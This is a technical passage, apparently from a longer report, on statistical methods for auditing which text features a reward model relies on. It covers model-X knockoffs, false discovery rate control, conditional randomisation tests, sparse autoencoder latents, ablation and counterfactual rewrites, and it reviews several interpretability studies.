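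A knockoff must keep a feature's correlations with the other features, which shuffling the feature's values would destroy. Suppose length raises the score, lists have no effect, and the two have a correlation of 0.5. Lists still correlate with the score, because long answers tend to contain them. A shuffled column for lists would not correlate with the score, so lists would wrongly appear to matter when compared with it. A knockoff of lists keeps the correlation of 0.5 with length, so it correlates with the score exactly as strongly as lists do.

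### Two conditions on the copies

As before, let $d=(d_1,\dots,d_K)$ be the feature differences between two answers to a prompt, and $g$ the difference in their scores. Write $\tilde d$ for the copies. They must meet two conditions, which Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016), in *Panning for Gold*, state as follows:

1. Swapping any set of features with their copies leaves the joint distribution of all $2K$ values unchanged. With two features, for example, $(d_1,d_2,\tilde d_1,\tilde d_2)$ must have the same distribution as $(d_1,\tilde d_2,\tilde d_1,d_2)$.
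2. Given the original features, the copies carry no further information about the score. This is always true if the auditor generates them without looking at the scores.

A feature counts as irrelevant if the score is independent of it given all the other features. This is the stricter of the two null hypotheses about added information from the start of the report, so a U-shaped effect or an interaction counts as reliance. Reliance in this sense need not be causal. In the earlier example of a grader who errs on one answer in ten, a knockoff analysis would correctly report length, even though padding an answer would not change its score.

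### The linear and model-X versions

Barber and Candès (2015), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate via Knockoffs*, introduced knockoffs for linear regression. The knockoff copies reproduce the correlations in the sample itself, so the auditor doesn't need to know anything about the distribution of the features. But the score must be a linear function of the features plus normal noise with equal variance, and the standard construction requires at least twice as many observations as features. Statisticians call this version fixed-X because it treats the feature table as fixed.

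The model-X version (Candès et al., 2018) treats the features as random. It works with any number of features and any relation between them and the score, but the auditor has to know the features' joint distribution. This trade-off is reasonable for reward models because nobody can write down how a large network's score depends on 300 text properties, but an auditor can estimate the properties' joint distribution by measuring them on a very large number of answers. It is even better for human preference data, where texts are plentiful but judgements are expensive to collect.

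A method without p-values is also useful when the data are choices between two answers, because p-values from logistic regression can be too small. When Candès and colleagues simulated logistic regressions with 500 observations and 200 features, an irrelevant feature had a p-value below 0.05 in 17% to 19% of cases, rather than the expected 5%. With 3,000 observations and 1,000 features, applying Benjamini–Hochberg to such p-values at a 10% target gave a false discovery rate above 50%, while model-X knockoffs kept to the target.

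Both versions guarantee their error rate at any sample size, unlike the debiased lasso, which relies on large samples. The model-X version requires independent observations, so each prompt should contribute only one pair of answers.

### Copying normally distributed features

Suppose the features have a joint normal distribution with mean 0, variance 1 and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The auditor can then draw the copies from

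$$\tilde d\mid d\;\sim\;N\Big(d-S\,\Sigma^{-1}d,\;\;2S-S\,\Sigma^{-1}S\Big),$$

where $S$ is a diagonal matrix with entries $s_1,\dots,s_K$. The correlation between feature $j$ and its own copy is $1-s_j$. Large values of $s_j$ are better, because a feature cannot clearly beat a copy that is almost identical to it. The limit is that no $s_j$ can be negative and $2\Sigma-S$ cannot have negative eigenvalues.

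For length and lists with a correlation of 0.5, setting both entries to 0.75 simplifies the formula to

$$\tilde d_{\text{length}}=0.5\,d_{\text{lists}}+u_1,\qquad \tilde d_{\text{lists}}=0.5\,d_{\text{length}}+u_2,$$

where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are normal noise with variance 0.75 and covariance 0.375. The copy of length is the best prediction of length from lists, plus noise with the same variance as the prediction error. If length has a weight of 0.5 and lists have a weight of 0, then length has a covariance of 0.5 with the score and its copy only 0.125. Lists and their copy both have a covariance of 0.25, so neither has an advantage.

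Text features are rarely normally distributed, and word counts have a long upper tail. A common shortcut is to make copies that match only the features' means and covariances, but *Robust inference with knockoffs* (Barber, Candès and Samworth, 2018) points to cases where this fails to control the false discovery rate because the true distribution has heavy tails. Taking the logarithm of length before computing differences should help. An exact algorithm for any distribution draws each copy in turn, given all the other features and the copies already drawn, but the calculations can be very difficult. Internal features such as sparse autoencoder latents, which are zero on most texts, are even harder to copy.

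### From the copies to a list

With the copies in hand, the auditor proceeds in four steps:

1. Fit a model that predicts the score from all $2K$ columns.
2. Record how important each column is to the model. Let $Z_j$ be the importance of feature $j$ and $\tilde Z_j$ that of its copy. For a lasso, these can be the absolute weights.
3. Compute $W_j=Z_j-\tilde Z_j$, which is large and positive when the original is much more useful than the copy.
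4. Find the smallest threshold $T>0$ at which the estimated share of false findings is at most the target $\alpha$, and report every feature with $W_j\ge T$. The estimate at a threshold $t$ is

$$\widehat{\text{FDP}}(t)=\frac{1+\#\{j:W_j\le -t\}}{\#\{j:W_j\ge t\}}.$$

The auditor may use any measure of importance for which swapping a feature with its copy swaps their values. They could fit both a lasso and a random forest and use whichever has the smaller cross-validation error, as long as the procedure treats originals and copies alike.

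Suppose 16 features have these values of $W$, in order of size: 6.1, 5.4, 4.8, 4.1, 3.7, 3.2, 2.9, −2.5, 2.2, 2.0, 1.8, −1.5, 1.1, −0.9, 0.7 and −0.4. Some of the possible thresholds are:

| Threshold $t$ | Features with $W\ge t$ | Features with $W\le -t$ | Estimated share of false findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 | 7 | 0 | 1/7 = 14% |
| 2.5 | 7 | 1 | 2/7 = 29% |
| 1.8 | 10 | 1 | 2/10 = 20% |
| 1.1 | 11 | 2 | 3/11 = 27% |

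At a 20% target, the threshold is 1.8 and the auditor reports ten features. At 15%, the threshold is 2.9 and the auditor reports seven. At 10%, the auditor reports none. The numerator is always at least 1, so a 10% target requires at least 10 findings and a 5% target at least 20.

Barber and Candès also describe a version without the added 1 in the numerator. It would report ten features here at a target of 10%, but it controls only a modified rate, which adds $1/\alpha$ to the number of findings in the denominator. The difference matters most for short lists. If no feature has any effect, the $W$ with the largest absolute value is positive half the time, and whenever it is positive, this version reports at least one feature. Its actual false discovery rate in that case is therefore at least 50%, so an auditor should keep the added 1.

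### Why the error rate is bounded

Swapping an irrelevant feature with its copy leaves the joint distribution of features, copies and scores unchanged. The swap flips the sign of $W_j$ but doesn't change any other $W$. A positive $W_j$ is therefore as likely as a negative one of the same size. Given the sizes, the signs of $W_j$ for the irrelevant features behave like independent flips of a fair coin.

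So, on average, as many irrelevant features lie above $t$ as below $-t$. The auditor doesn't know which features are irrelevant, but can count all the features below $-t$, which include every irrelevant one there.

To turn this into a bound, let $R$ be the number of reported features, $V_+$ the number of irrelevant features with $W_j\ge T$, and $V_-$ the number with $W_j\le -T$. Whenever $R$ is above zero, the choice of $T$ ensures that $1+\#\{W_j\le -T\}\le\alpha R$, so the share of false findings satisfies

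$$\frac{V_+}{R}\;\le\;\alpha\,\frac{V_+}{1+\#\{j:W_j\le -T\}}\;\le\;\alpha\,\frac{V_+}{1+V_-}.$$

The last fraction averages at most 1. Suppose the threshold is fixed in advance and $N$ irrelevant features lie beyond it in one direction or the other. Then $V_+$ is the number of heads in $N$ fair coin tosses, $V_-$ is the number of tails, and the average of $V_+/(1+V_-)$ is exactly $1-2^{-N}$.

The real threshold depends on the data, so the argument needs one more step. Barber and Candès treat the search for the threshold as a sequence that starts at the smallest value and moves up. The fraction's expected value never increases from one step to the next, and the decision to stop uses only what the search has already revealed. Under those conditions, the fraction's average is at most 1 whatever stopping rule is used.

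### Fitting a surrogate for the reward model

A reward model scores texts, but a knockoff is a row of feature values with no corresponding text, so the reward model can't score it. The importance measures have to come from a surrogate, a second model that predicts the reward model's scores from the features and their knockoffs. The reward model runs only once on each original answer.

A poor surrogate lowers power but does not invalidate the error-rate guarantee, because with any surrogate, the signs for irrelevant features are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative. Candès and colleagues give an example with two independent yes-or-no features, each present half the time, and an outcome that is 1 when exactly one of them is present. Neither feature alone is correlated with the outcome. A lasso without interaction terms would probably miss both, while a random forest could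 find them.

Knockoffs produce only a list of selected features, without effect sizes or confidence intervals, and $W_j$ has no natural unit. An auditor who wants to know how much a reward model favours list formatting still has to estimate that separately, preferably on new prompts.

### If the feature distribution is wrong

An auditor has to estimate the distribution of text features, so the copies will be imperfect. Barber and colleagues measure the imperfection for each feature with a quantity $\widehat{\text{KL}}_j$. It is the logarithm of how much more likely the observed features and copies are than the same data with feature $j$ and its copy swapped. For perfect copies it is zero. They prove that

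$$\text{FDR}\;\le\;\min_{\epsilon\ge 0}\Big\{\alpha e^{\epsilon}+P\Big(\max_j\widehat{\text{KL}}_j>\epsilon\Big)\Big\},$$

where the maximum is over irrelevant features. If all these values are at most 0.1, a 10% target gives a true rate of at most 11.1%. They also show that the bound is nearly as tight as possible for a guarantee that covers every method of selection.

Knockoffs require very accurate estimates of how each feature depends on the others. With 300 features and 10,000 prompts, if the estimated odds between any two values of a feature, given the others, are never wrong by more than 0.1%, the false discovery rate is guaranteed to stay below about 16.5% for a 10% target. Scoring more prompts with knockoffs built from the same estimates makes this bound worse, because small flaws are easier to detect in a larger sample.

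If the features are normally distributed, the auditor can estimate their covariances from unscored pairs. Let $n$ be the number of scored pairs, and suppose each column of $\Sigma^{-1}$ has at most $q$ nonzero entries. Under some further conditions, the number of unscored pairs should be much larger than $n\,q\,(\log K)^2$. For $n=1{,}000$ human comparisons, $K=300$ features and $q=5$, that is much more than 160,000 pairs.

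These calculations describe the worst case, in which the importance measure exploits the flaws in the copies. Ordinary measures are based on correlation with the score, and Candès and colleagues found them much less sensitive to these flaws. In a simulation with 800 observations and 1,500 features, a covariance matrix estimate that was off by nearly 50% barely changed power or the false discovery rate. Even at almost 100% error, the false discovery rate stayed below the 10% target. The errors in that simulation made the copies too similar to the originals, which mainly reduces power, so other kinds of error might do more harm.

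The auditor can reuse the earlier check with a real feature table and invented scores, this time counting false findings instead of checking intervals. Candès and colleagues ran this check with real genetic data before using knockoffs to study a disease.

### Strongly correlated features

Near-duplicate features are hard to select with knockoffs. If word count and token count have a correlation of 0.95 and the auditor uses the same $s$ for both, $s$ can be at most 0.1. Each feature then has a correlation of at least 0.9 with its own copy and has little chance of scoring higher than that copy. *A Powerful and Precise Feature-level Filter using Group Knockoffs* (2024) adds that it is also hard to distinguish a relevant feature from a very similar irrelevant one when fitting the model. When effects are weak, the sample needed to distinguish the two features can be enormous.

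Testing groups of features avoids both problems. The null hypothesis is then that the score is independent of the whole group given all the features outside it (*Controlled Variable Selection from Summary Statistics Only?*, 2024). The joint distribution only has to stay the same when entire groups are swapped with their copies, so the copies can differ more from their originals. *The knockoff filter for FDR control in group-sparse and multitask regression* (2016) defines the error rate for groups as the expected share of reported groups that are false. An auditor who reports a group containing word count, token count and number of paragraphs can say that the score depends on at least one of them, but not which one.

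Candès and colleagues used a simpler approach in their study of Crohn's disease. They sorted 377,749 genetic variants into 71,145 clusters and tested one representative of each, which kept all pairwise correlations below 0.5. With text features, the auditor should form the groups before looking at any scores.

Correlated estimates can be a more serious problem than correlated features. Li and Fithian (2021), in *Whiteout*, show that fixed-X knockoffs are equivalent to adding noise to the least-squares weights until their errors are uncorrelated, then using the sign of each noisy weight as the test. If many weights share a large common error, removing the correlation takes so much noise that it hides the real effects.

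Their main example compares many treatments with one control group. With a million treatments, groups of equal size and real effects of 5.25 standard errors, any fixed-X knockoff method with a 5% target makes at most 84 findings on average, even if its user knows the true effects. A Bonferroni correction would detect about 40% of the real effects. An auditor would face a similar problem when comparing 200 answer styles with the same set of plain answers, because an error in the plain answers' average score shifts all 200 estimates together. Benjamini–Hochberg or Bonferroni is a better choice there. Features that all have the same positive correlation with one another don't cause this problem, because the errors in their estimated weights are negatively correlated.

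### Lists that change from run to run

The copies are random, so two auditors with the same data can report different features. Candès and colleagues ran their analysis of Crohn's disease ten times. The runs selected 18 clusters on average, but 38 clusters appeared at least once. Only five appeared in all ten runs, and 11 appeared in just one. A later study with about ten times as many participants confirmed four of the five clusters that appeared in every run and four of the 11 that appeared once.

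Instead of relying on one run, Ren and Barber (2022), in *Derandomized knockoffs*, combine several with e-values. An e-value is a nonnegative measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. In each run, every feature gets

$$e_j=\frac{K\cdot\mathbf 1\{W_j\ge T\}}{1+\#\{k:W_k\le -T\}},$$

where $\mathbf 1\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The auditor averages each feature's values over the runs, finds the largest $k$ for which at least $k$ features have an average of $K/(\alpha k)$ or more, and reports those features.

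For example, suppose there are 300 features and ten runs, each with a target of 5%, and every run selects 20 features and has no $W$ below $-T$. Each selected feature gets a value of 300 in that run. A feature selected in eight of the ten runs averages 240, and one selected in four averages 120. If exactly 20 features are selected in at least half the runs, the cutoff for a final target of 10% is $300/(0.1\times 20)=150$. All 20 meet the cutoff, but a feature that averages 120 does not.

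The coin-toss argument shows that the sum of these values over all irrelevant features averages at most $K$. A single irrelevant feature's value may average more than 1, but the bound on the sum is enough to limit the expected share of false findings. If the final list has $R$ features, each has $e_j\ge K/(\alpha R)$, so each irrelevant feature on the list adds $1/R\le\alpha e_j/K$ to the share of false findings. Adding these up and applying the bound gives an expected share of at most $\alpha$. The argument also holds for values averaged over any number of runs, however strongly the runs depend on one another. In Ren and Barber's experiments, averaging made the lists much more stable with similar power.

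### When only a few features matter

The minimum of $1/\alpha$ findings is a serious weakness if a reward model relies on only a few of the listed features. At a 10% target the minimum is ten, so if only five effects are real, the method will usually report nothing, however strong the evidence for each. Luo, Fithian and Lei (2022), in *Improving knockoffs with conditional calibration*, simulated 1,000 comparisons, ten of which had real effects. At a 20% target, knockoffs found far more of the ten than Benjamini–Hochberg did, but they failed at smaller targets.

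Luo and colleagues correct this by adding a second test for each feature that the ordinary method leaves out. When the ordinary method selects no features, it has used little of its allowance for false findings, so the second test can use the rest. The combined list always contains every feature on the original list and has the same guarantee. Their implementation is for linear regression, and its main drawback is the extra computation.

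Guan, Ren and Apley (2025), in *One-at-a-time knockoffs*, attribute much of the lost power to fitting originals and copies together, which doubles the number of columns and makes every weight less precise. They instead replace one feature at a time with its copy, so each regression keeps the original size. The copies also have to meet fewer conditions and can differ more from their originals. In linear simulations and a genetic dataset, the method had higher power, often by a wide margin.

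In its basic form, with the added 1, the one-at-a-time method still needs at least ten findings at a 10% target. A version with several copies of each feature can lower this minimum, to one with ten copies and a suitable cutoff. However, the basic guarantee holds only approximately, for large numbers of features whose $W$ values are not too dependent. Guan and colleagues can restore an exact guarantee with a calibration similar to that of Luo and colleagues.

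An auditor who expects only a handful of real effects may do better applying Holm's procedure to regression p-values, because it can select as few as one feature. Knockoffs are more attractive when dozens of features probably matter and a few false ones on the list would do little harm.

### The conditional randomisation test

Sometimes the claim is about one feature, such as agreement with the user. The conditional randomisation test, which Candès and colleagues proposed alongside model-X knockoffs, gives a p-value for a single feature under the same assumption:

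1. Choose a measure of the feature's importance, such as its absolute lasso weight, and compute it on the real data.
2. Replace the feature's column with random values drawn from its distribution given the other features, and compute the importance again.
3. Repeat the second step $B$ times. The p-value is

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{\text{redraws with importance at least as large as the real one}\}}{B+1}.$$

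If the feature is irrelevant, the real column is another draw from the same distribution, so its importance is equally likely to take any rank among the $B+1$ values. The auditor needs only the distribution of this feature given the others. For a yes-or-no label such as agreement, the difference between two answers is −1, 0 or 1, so the auditor needs to estimate only three probabilities for each pair.

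With one feature, 999 redraws are usually enough. With 300 features and a Bonferroni correction at the 5% level, the test must be able to produce a p-value as small as 1 in 6,000, which takes at least 5,999 redraws per feature and about 1.8 million model fits in total. In a simulation with 400 observations and 600 features, Candès and colleagues found that the test had more power than knockoffs but took about three years of computing time, while knockoffs took six hours.

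## Do these guarantees carry over to features found by sparse autoencoders?

The guarantees carry over only in part. A sparse autoencoder splits a network's activations into thousands of internal features, and an auditor can test these in the same way as word counts or labels. But these features violate the assumptions of the usual knockoff construction. Even a valid finding shows only that a feature carries information about the response, so the auditor still has to check that the network uses the feature and that its name describes it accurately.

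### From activations to latents

When a language model reads a text, each layer turns every token into a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The individual numbers are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is that the network represents more concepts than it has numbers, by giving each concept its own direction. Researchers train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to recover these directions. An SAE rewrites the vector $h$ as a much longer list $z$ with few nonzero entries, then rebuilds $h$ from that list:

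$$z=\text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h-b)\big),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b.$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Some SAEs instead penalise the absolute size of the entries, as the lasso does. Training adjusts the two matrices and $b$ to bring $\hat h$ close to $h$. Each entry of $z$ is called a latent. Column $j$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$, written $v_j$, is the direction that latent $j$ contributes to the rebuilt vector.

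An SAE can reconstruct activations closely without learning the right latents. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four SAE designs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others. Each design reproduced 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, and the best recovered 43%. An error rate for a list of latents therefore applies only to the SAE they came from, and another SAE trained on the same network could yield different candidates.

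### Latents in reward models

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, trained small reward models on about 102,000 pairs of answers from safety datasets, then trained an SAE with 16,384 latents on their activations. They added up each latent's activation over the chosen answers, $a^+$, and over the rejected ones, $a^-$, and ranked the latents by the size of

$$s=\frac{a^+-a^-}{a^++a^-+C},$$

where the constant $C$ stops rarely active latents from getting extreme values. GPT-4o rated the top latents for relevance to safety, and 32 got the highest rating.

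To check these latents, Shi and colleagues used them to rank the training pairs by how strongly they favoured safe answers. They then swapped the choices in the top 5% of pairs and retrained. The smaller model's safety accuracy fell from 92% to 72%, while its accuracy on ordinary chat stayed at about 90%. Swapping a random 5% left safety accuracy at 93%. This shows that the latents identify pairs that matter for safety. But the researchers never switched a latent off in this experiment, so it does not show that the original reward model's score depends on any of them.

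Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built the latents into the reward model. Its score is a weighted sum, $r=\sum_j w_j z_j$, so latent $j$ contributes $w_j z_j$. GPT-4o described the latents based on texts that activated them. Zhang and colleagues then rescaled the weight of the latent most associated with safe answers. The scores of safe answers to safety prompts rose, while other scores barely changed. The formula guarantees that some scores will change, so the experiment is informative because it shows which ones did. The method requires training a new reward model and can't explain an existing one.

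Riggs and Brinkmann (2024), in *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, studied an existing reward model with about 7 billion parameters. They selected the 2,000 pairs of answers with the largest reward gaps out of roughly 155,000. They used gradients to estimate the effect of each of 32,000 latents in a layer, then removed the top 300 one at a time and rescored the answers. Some of the latents responded to phrases such as "You're right" and "I stand corrected". Adding these phrases to an answer raised its reward, and removing three of the latents reversed part of the increase. Latents for film titles and famous people also seemed important, but Riggs could not exploit them by writing new prompts.

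The post gives no error rates. Its search used the most extreme pairs, so the effects are probably smaller on ordinary answers. One commenter asked whether reading high-scoring answers and editing them would have led to the same discoveries. Riggs thought latents could do better but had not compared the two methods.

### Latents in preference data

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, studied human choices instead of a reward model. They trained an SAE on the difference between the text embeddings (vectors that summarise a text) of the two answers in each pair. The SAE had only 32 latents per dataset, with about four active for each pair. One language model described each latent from five pairs, and another judged which answer fitted the description better in 300 new pairs. Movva and colleagues kept a description only if the correlation between these judgements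 and the latent was significant after a Bonferroni correction. They then estimated each latent's effect on human choices using a logistic regression that controlled for length. On LMArena, a public site where people compare chatbots, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points.

Of these four studies, this one tests its descriptions of latents most carefully, but the standard is still low. With 300 pairs and a correction for 32 latents, a description can pass with a correlation of about 0.18, which accounts for about 3% of the latent's variance. Movva and colleagues treat the descriptions as a starting point and note that the latents may not cause people's choices. They also swapped the choices in the 1,000 pairs where the refusal latent was strongest, which raised a new reward model's accuracy on a safety benchmark from 9% to 46%, where guessing would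 give 25%.

### Knockoffs for 512 latents

None of these studies controlled the share of false latents on its list. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, tried to do so with knockoffs. The study used an SAE with 32,768 latents for one layer of Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters. Enkhbayar recorded the latents' activations on 4,096 sentences from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative, and kept the 512 latents with the highest average activation.

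Enkhbayar then generated a Gaussian copy of each latent and predicted the sentiment label from all 1,024 columns, using logistic regression with a lasso penalty. The absolute weights gave the knockoff statistics $W_j$. With a false discovery rate target of 10%, the threshold was 0.158, and 129 latents passed. Enkhbayar concluded that about 25% of the latents carry real information about sentiment and that the rest are noise or spurious correlations.

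Cutting the list to 512 did not bias the test, because that step used only the activations, not the labels. But the conclusion about the other 75% is wrong. Controlling the false discovery rate limits the share of false findings but not the number of relevant latents the filter misses. Of the 512 statistics, 332 were positive and at most 180 were negative. Irrelevant latents should be split about evenly between positive and negative, so the excess of 152 suggests at least about 150 relevant latents, more than the filter selected. Enkhbayar also calls the latents with the most negative statistics misleading, but chance alone can produce such values.

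### Problems with the 10% guarantee

The study draws the copies from a formula for normally distributed features, although it describes its guarantee as free of assumptions about normality. Latents are far from normal, and one of the top ten was active on only 5% of the sentences. A latent like this is zero on most texts and, in most SAEs, never negative, while its copy has Gaussian noise added everywhere and so is almost never exactly zero. The two columns are easy to tell apart, so swapping them changes the joint distribution and the exact guarantee no longer applies.

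It is unclear how much harm this does. The copies still roughly match the latents' means and covariances, and in simulations by Candès and colleagues, ordinary importance measures tolerated quite large errors in the copies. But a handful of sentences can determine the weight of a rarely active latent, and matching only the covariances can fail for heavy-tailed features like these. Enkhbayar could have measured the harm by repeating the analysis with invented labels. More text would also help, and unlabelled film reviews cost almost nothing to collect. Enkhbayar estimated the covariance matrix for 512 latents, which has 131,328 distinct entries, from the same 4,096 sentences.

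The study used one random seed, so it does not show how many of the 129 latents would appear again with new copies. Averaging e-values over several runs would address this.

Enkhbayar also cites a classifier's 77.4% accuracy as evidence that the latents carry real information, but measured it on the sentences used to fit the classifier. Enkhbayar describes the classifier in one passage as using only the selected latents, and in another as using all 1,024 columns. The difference matters because an ordinary regression on 1,024 columns of pure noise would classify about 72% of the 4,096 training sentences correctly, compared with 57% for 129 columns. The lasso penalty would lower these figures somewhat, but only accuracy on new sentences would show whether the latents carry real information.

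The study was not the first to use knockoffs in interpretability, although it claims to be. *Knockoffs-based False Discovery Rate Control and Simplification for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) cites work that used them to explain image classifiers.

### Replacing the sentiment label with a reward score

Even with perfect copies, the study could not have shown that Pythia-70M uses the selected latents, because the response variable was each sentence's label, not the network's own output. A latent for the word "dreadful" predicts a negative label because people write "dreadful" in negative reviews, and it would do so even if no later layer used it. Enkhbayar acknowledges that association with the label does not imply causal importance.

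An auditor could run the same analysis on a reward model, with the model's own latents as the features and its score as the response variable. The network itself would then compute the response variable. As before, each data point should be the difference between two answers to the same prompt.

A selected latent would then help predict the score even when the auditor already knows the other 511. This is closer to showing that the reward model relies on the latent, but it still falls short, because the 32,256 latents left out of the analysis may affect the score and correlate with those left in. Whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct may do the same. The same problem arose with the inaccurate correctness grader.

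Using rewards to train an SAE can also make its latents misleading. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE on a language model's activations during high-reward and low-reward reasoning. Its latents scored 0.79 at separating the two groups, where 1 is perfect, while an SAE trained without the rewards scored 0.01. They concluded that the separation came from fitting the sample, and that the latents mostly tracked whether a solution looked complete. An auditor should therefore train the SAE without rewards or test its latents on new texts.

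### Comparing with randomised networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis without correction for multiple comparisons found regions that seemed to respond. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that AI research has a similar problem, because many methods give plausible explanations of untrained networks with random weights.

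The paper proposes a test based on a statistic that measures how well the explanation fits, such as the accuracy of a classifier that predicts sentiment from the activations. The test repeatedly randomises the network's weights and reruns the whole analysis each time. The p-value has the same formula as in the conditional randomisation test, with randomised networks in place of redrawn features, so twenty of them can give a p-value as low as 0.048. One experiment compared the language model BERT with 100 randomised versions of itself on 1,000 film reviews. Classifiers trained on BERT's activations did better than guessing at every layer, but at no layer were they significantly better than classifiers trained on the randomised networks. For parts of speech, they were significantly better only at the middle layers. Random layers preserve much of the information about which words a text contains,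 and those words alone are a good guide to its sentiment.

Enkhbayar's study also predicted the sentiment of film reviews, and latents from a randomised Pythia-70M might well have passed the same filter. These latents would not count as false discoveries, because they would carry information about the label.

Descriptions of latents can falsely appear meaningful in the same way. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on both trained and random transformers and had a language model describe the latents. The descriptions often predicted activations about equally well for both kinds of transformer. The gap was larger for small models such as Pythia-70M, so this objection is weaker for them. Korznikov and colleagues instead randomised parts of the SAE, and these SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability,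 compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

A randomised reward model still turns text into scores, so its scores can depend on length. Comparing it with the trained model therefore tests whether training created or strengthened that dependence, not whether the dependence exists. Full randomisation also erases everything the network learned as a language model. To isolate the effect of human preferences, an auditor could train the comparison networks on the same pairs with the choices shuffled, although training 20 reward models takes much more compute than drawing random weights.

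### Four kinds of failure

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates four ways in which an explanation can go wrong:

- Estimation error: the result varies with the sample, the random seed or the settings, or the analyst did not correct for multiple tests.
- Misspecification: no explanation of the chosen form fits the network well, as when a list of separate latents has to describe an interaction.
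- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- A mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim, as when information about sentiment becomes evidence that a network uses it.

Controlling the false discovery rate deals with part of the estimation error, and randomised networks can expose many mismatches. Neither helps much with non-identifiability, which the paper describes as the deepest problem, because more data does not help distinguish between explanations that make the same predictions.

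Its example has an input $X$ that is 0 or 1, two internal units that each copy it, and an output that is 1 if either unit is 1. Switching off one unit doesn't change the output, because the other still copies $X$. An explanation that uses only the first unit fits as well as one that uses only the second. If a reward model had two latents for flattery that worked like this, an auditor who removed them one at a time would conclude that neither mattered. Removing both would reveal the effect, and so would switching one on in an answer without flattery.

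### Switching a latent off

Removing a latent is still the most direct way to find out whether the score depends on it. For text $i$, the auditor subtracts the latent's contribution from the activations and lets the rest of the network compute a new score. The effect is

$$\delta_{ij}=r(h_i)-r(h_i-z_{ij}v_j),$$

where $r(h)$ is the score that the later layers compute from $h$. If the latent is active on several tokens, the auditor subtracts it from each.

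Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a version of this on six reward models in *SteerRM*. They generated 500 pairs of answers, identical except that one had Markdown formatting, and found the ten latents that responded to the formatting most strongly and consistently. Switching these off raised accuracy on the hardest part of a separate benchmark, which tests resistance to style, by an average of 7.3 points. This is better evidence of reliance than a correlation. However, they replaced the activations with the SAE's reconstruction, and in the layers they used, reconstruction alone shifted the reward by 0.65 to 1.14. The formula above avoids this by leaving the reconstruction error in place.

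Correlations are a poor substitute for this experiment because they generally cannot determine what an intervention will do, as Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* Suppose natural texts move the activations only in certain directions. Two networks can then give identical outputs on every natural text but respond differently when an auditor pushes the activations in some other direction. Any correlation, regression weight or knockoff statistic would be the same for both.

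Guo and colleagues also tested this on four language models. Where removing a latent had any effect, a linear prediction from correlations got the direction of the effect right in only 17% to 35% of cases, which is worse than guessing. This may be partly because the prediction used only the last token, so it predicted no change for latents that weren't active there. A prediction from the network's gradients was right in 91% to 97% of cases. Computing gradients takes much less compute than removing latents one by one, so an auditor can use them to shorten the list, as Riggs and Brinkmann did.

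An auditor who tests many latents by removing them needs to correct for multiple comparisons, with prompts as the unit of sampling. Removing almost any active latent changes the score a little, so if the null hypothesis is zero change, nearly every latent will have a significant effect given enough texts. It is more useful to test whether the average change exceeds a minimum size set in advance, or exceeds the change from removing a random direction of the same length.

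### From a latent to a word

Suppose removing latent 4,127 lowers the score. To report that the reward model rewards sycophancy, the auditor also has to show that latent 4,127 represents sycophancy. *BiasReducer* (2026) points out that a sparse decomposition does not by itself determine which latent represents which attribute, so it trains selected latents to represent attributes chosen beforehand. More often, researchers use a language model to name a latent based on the texts that activate it most.

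The texts that activate a latent most may not be representative of the rest, so the latent's name needs to be tested on other texts. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes a procedure in which a language model uses its own description of the latent to predict which held-out texts activate it. The score is the share of predictions that are correct, which can be misleading for sparse latents. If a latent is active on 200 of 10,000 texts, predicting that it is never active would be right 98% of the time.

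The auditor should report both the share of answers activating the latent that are flattering and the share of flattering answers that activate it. In this example, the first figure is 80%, so naming the latent "flattery" looks reasonable. But the second is only 32%, so removing the latent does not show how the reward model treats the other 340 flattering answers.

A latent's name can also have the wrong scope. The latents that Riggs and Brinkmann found respond to "You're right", which is a good answer when the user is right. A test of the name "sycophancy" therefore has to include both users who are right and users who are mistaken. If a latent is equally active for both, "agreement" is a better name.

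To claim that a sycophancy latent raises the score, an auditor must test both that the latent tracks sycophancy and that it raises the score. For a single latent chosen in advance, the auditor can run each test at the 5% level without correcting for multiple tests. If the claim is false, at least one of the two null hypotheses is true, so both tests reject at most 5% of the time. For a list of latents, the auditor can take the larger of the two p-values for each latent and apply Holm's procedure to the results. If a search produced the list, both tests need texts that the search did not use.

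## Can an auditor test a feature by editing the text?

An auditor can test a feature by changing it in an answer and scoring the answer again, as long as the edit changes little else. Regression and knockoffs use existing answers, so they can adjust only for properties that someone has measured. A good edit keeps the facts, tone and mistakes of the original, even if nobody has measured them, so any change in the score comes from the edited feature. But language models usually do the editing, and they often change more than the auditor asked for.

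### Scoring two versions of one answer

The auditor starts with answers labelled as having or lacking an attribute and asks a language model to rewrite each one, removing the attribute if it is present and adding it if it is absent. To test length, Reber and colleagues told the language model to make each answer longer or shorter and change nothing else. The original and its rewrite form a counterfactual pair, two answers to the same prompt that are meant to differ only in that attribute.

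For prompt $i$, let $d_i$ be the score of the version with the attribute minus the score of the version without it. The average $\bar d$ over the $n$ prompts estimates the causal effect. Its standard error is $s_d/\sqrt n$, where $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences. The auditor can test $\bar d/(s_d/\sqrt n)$ as an ordinary z-score.

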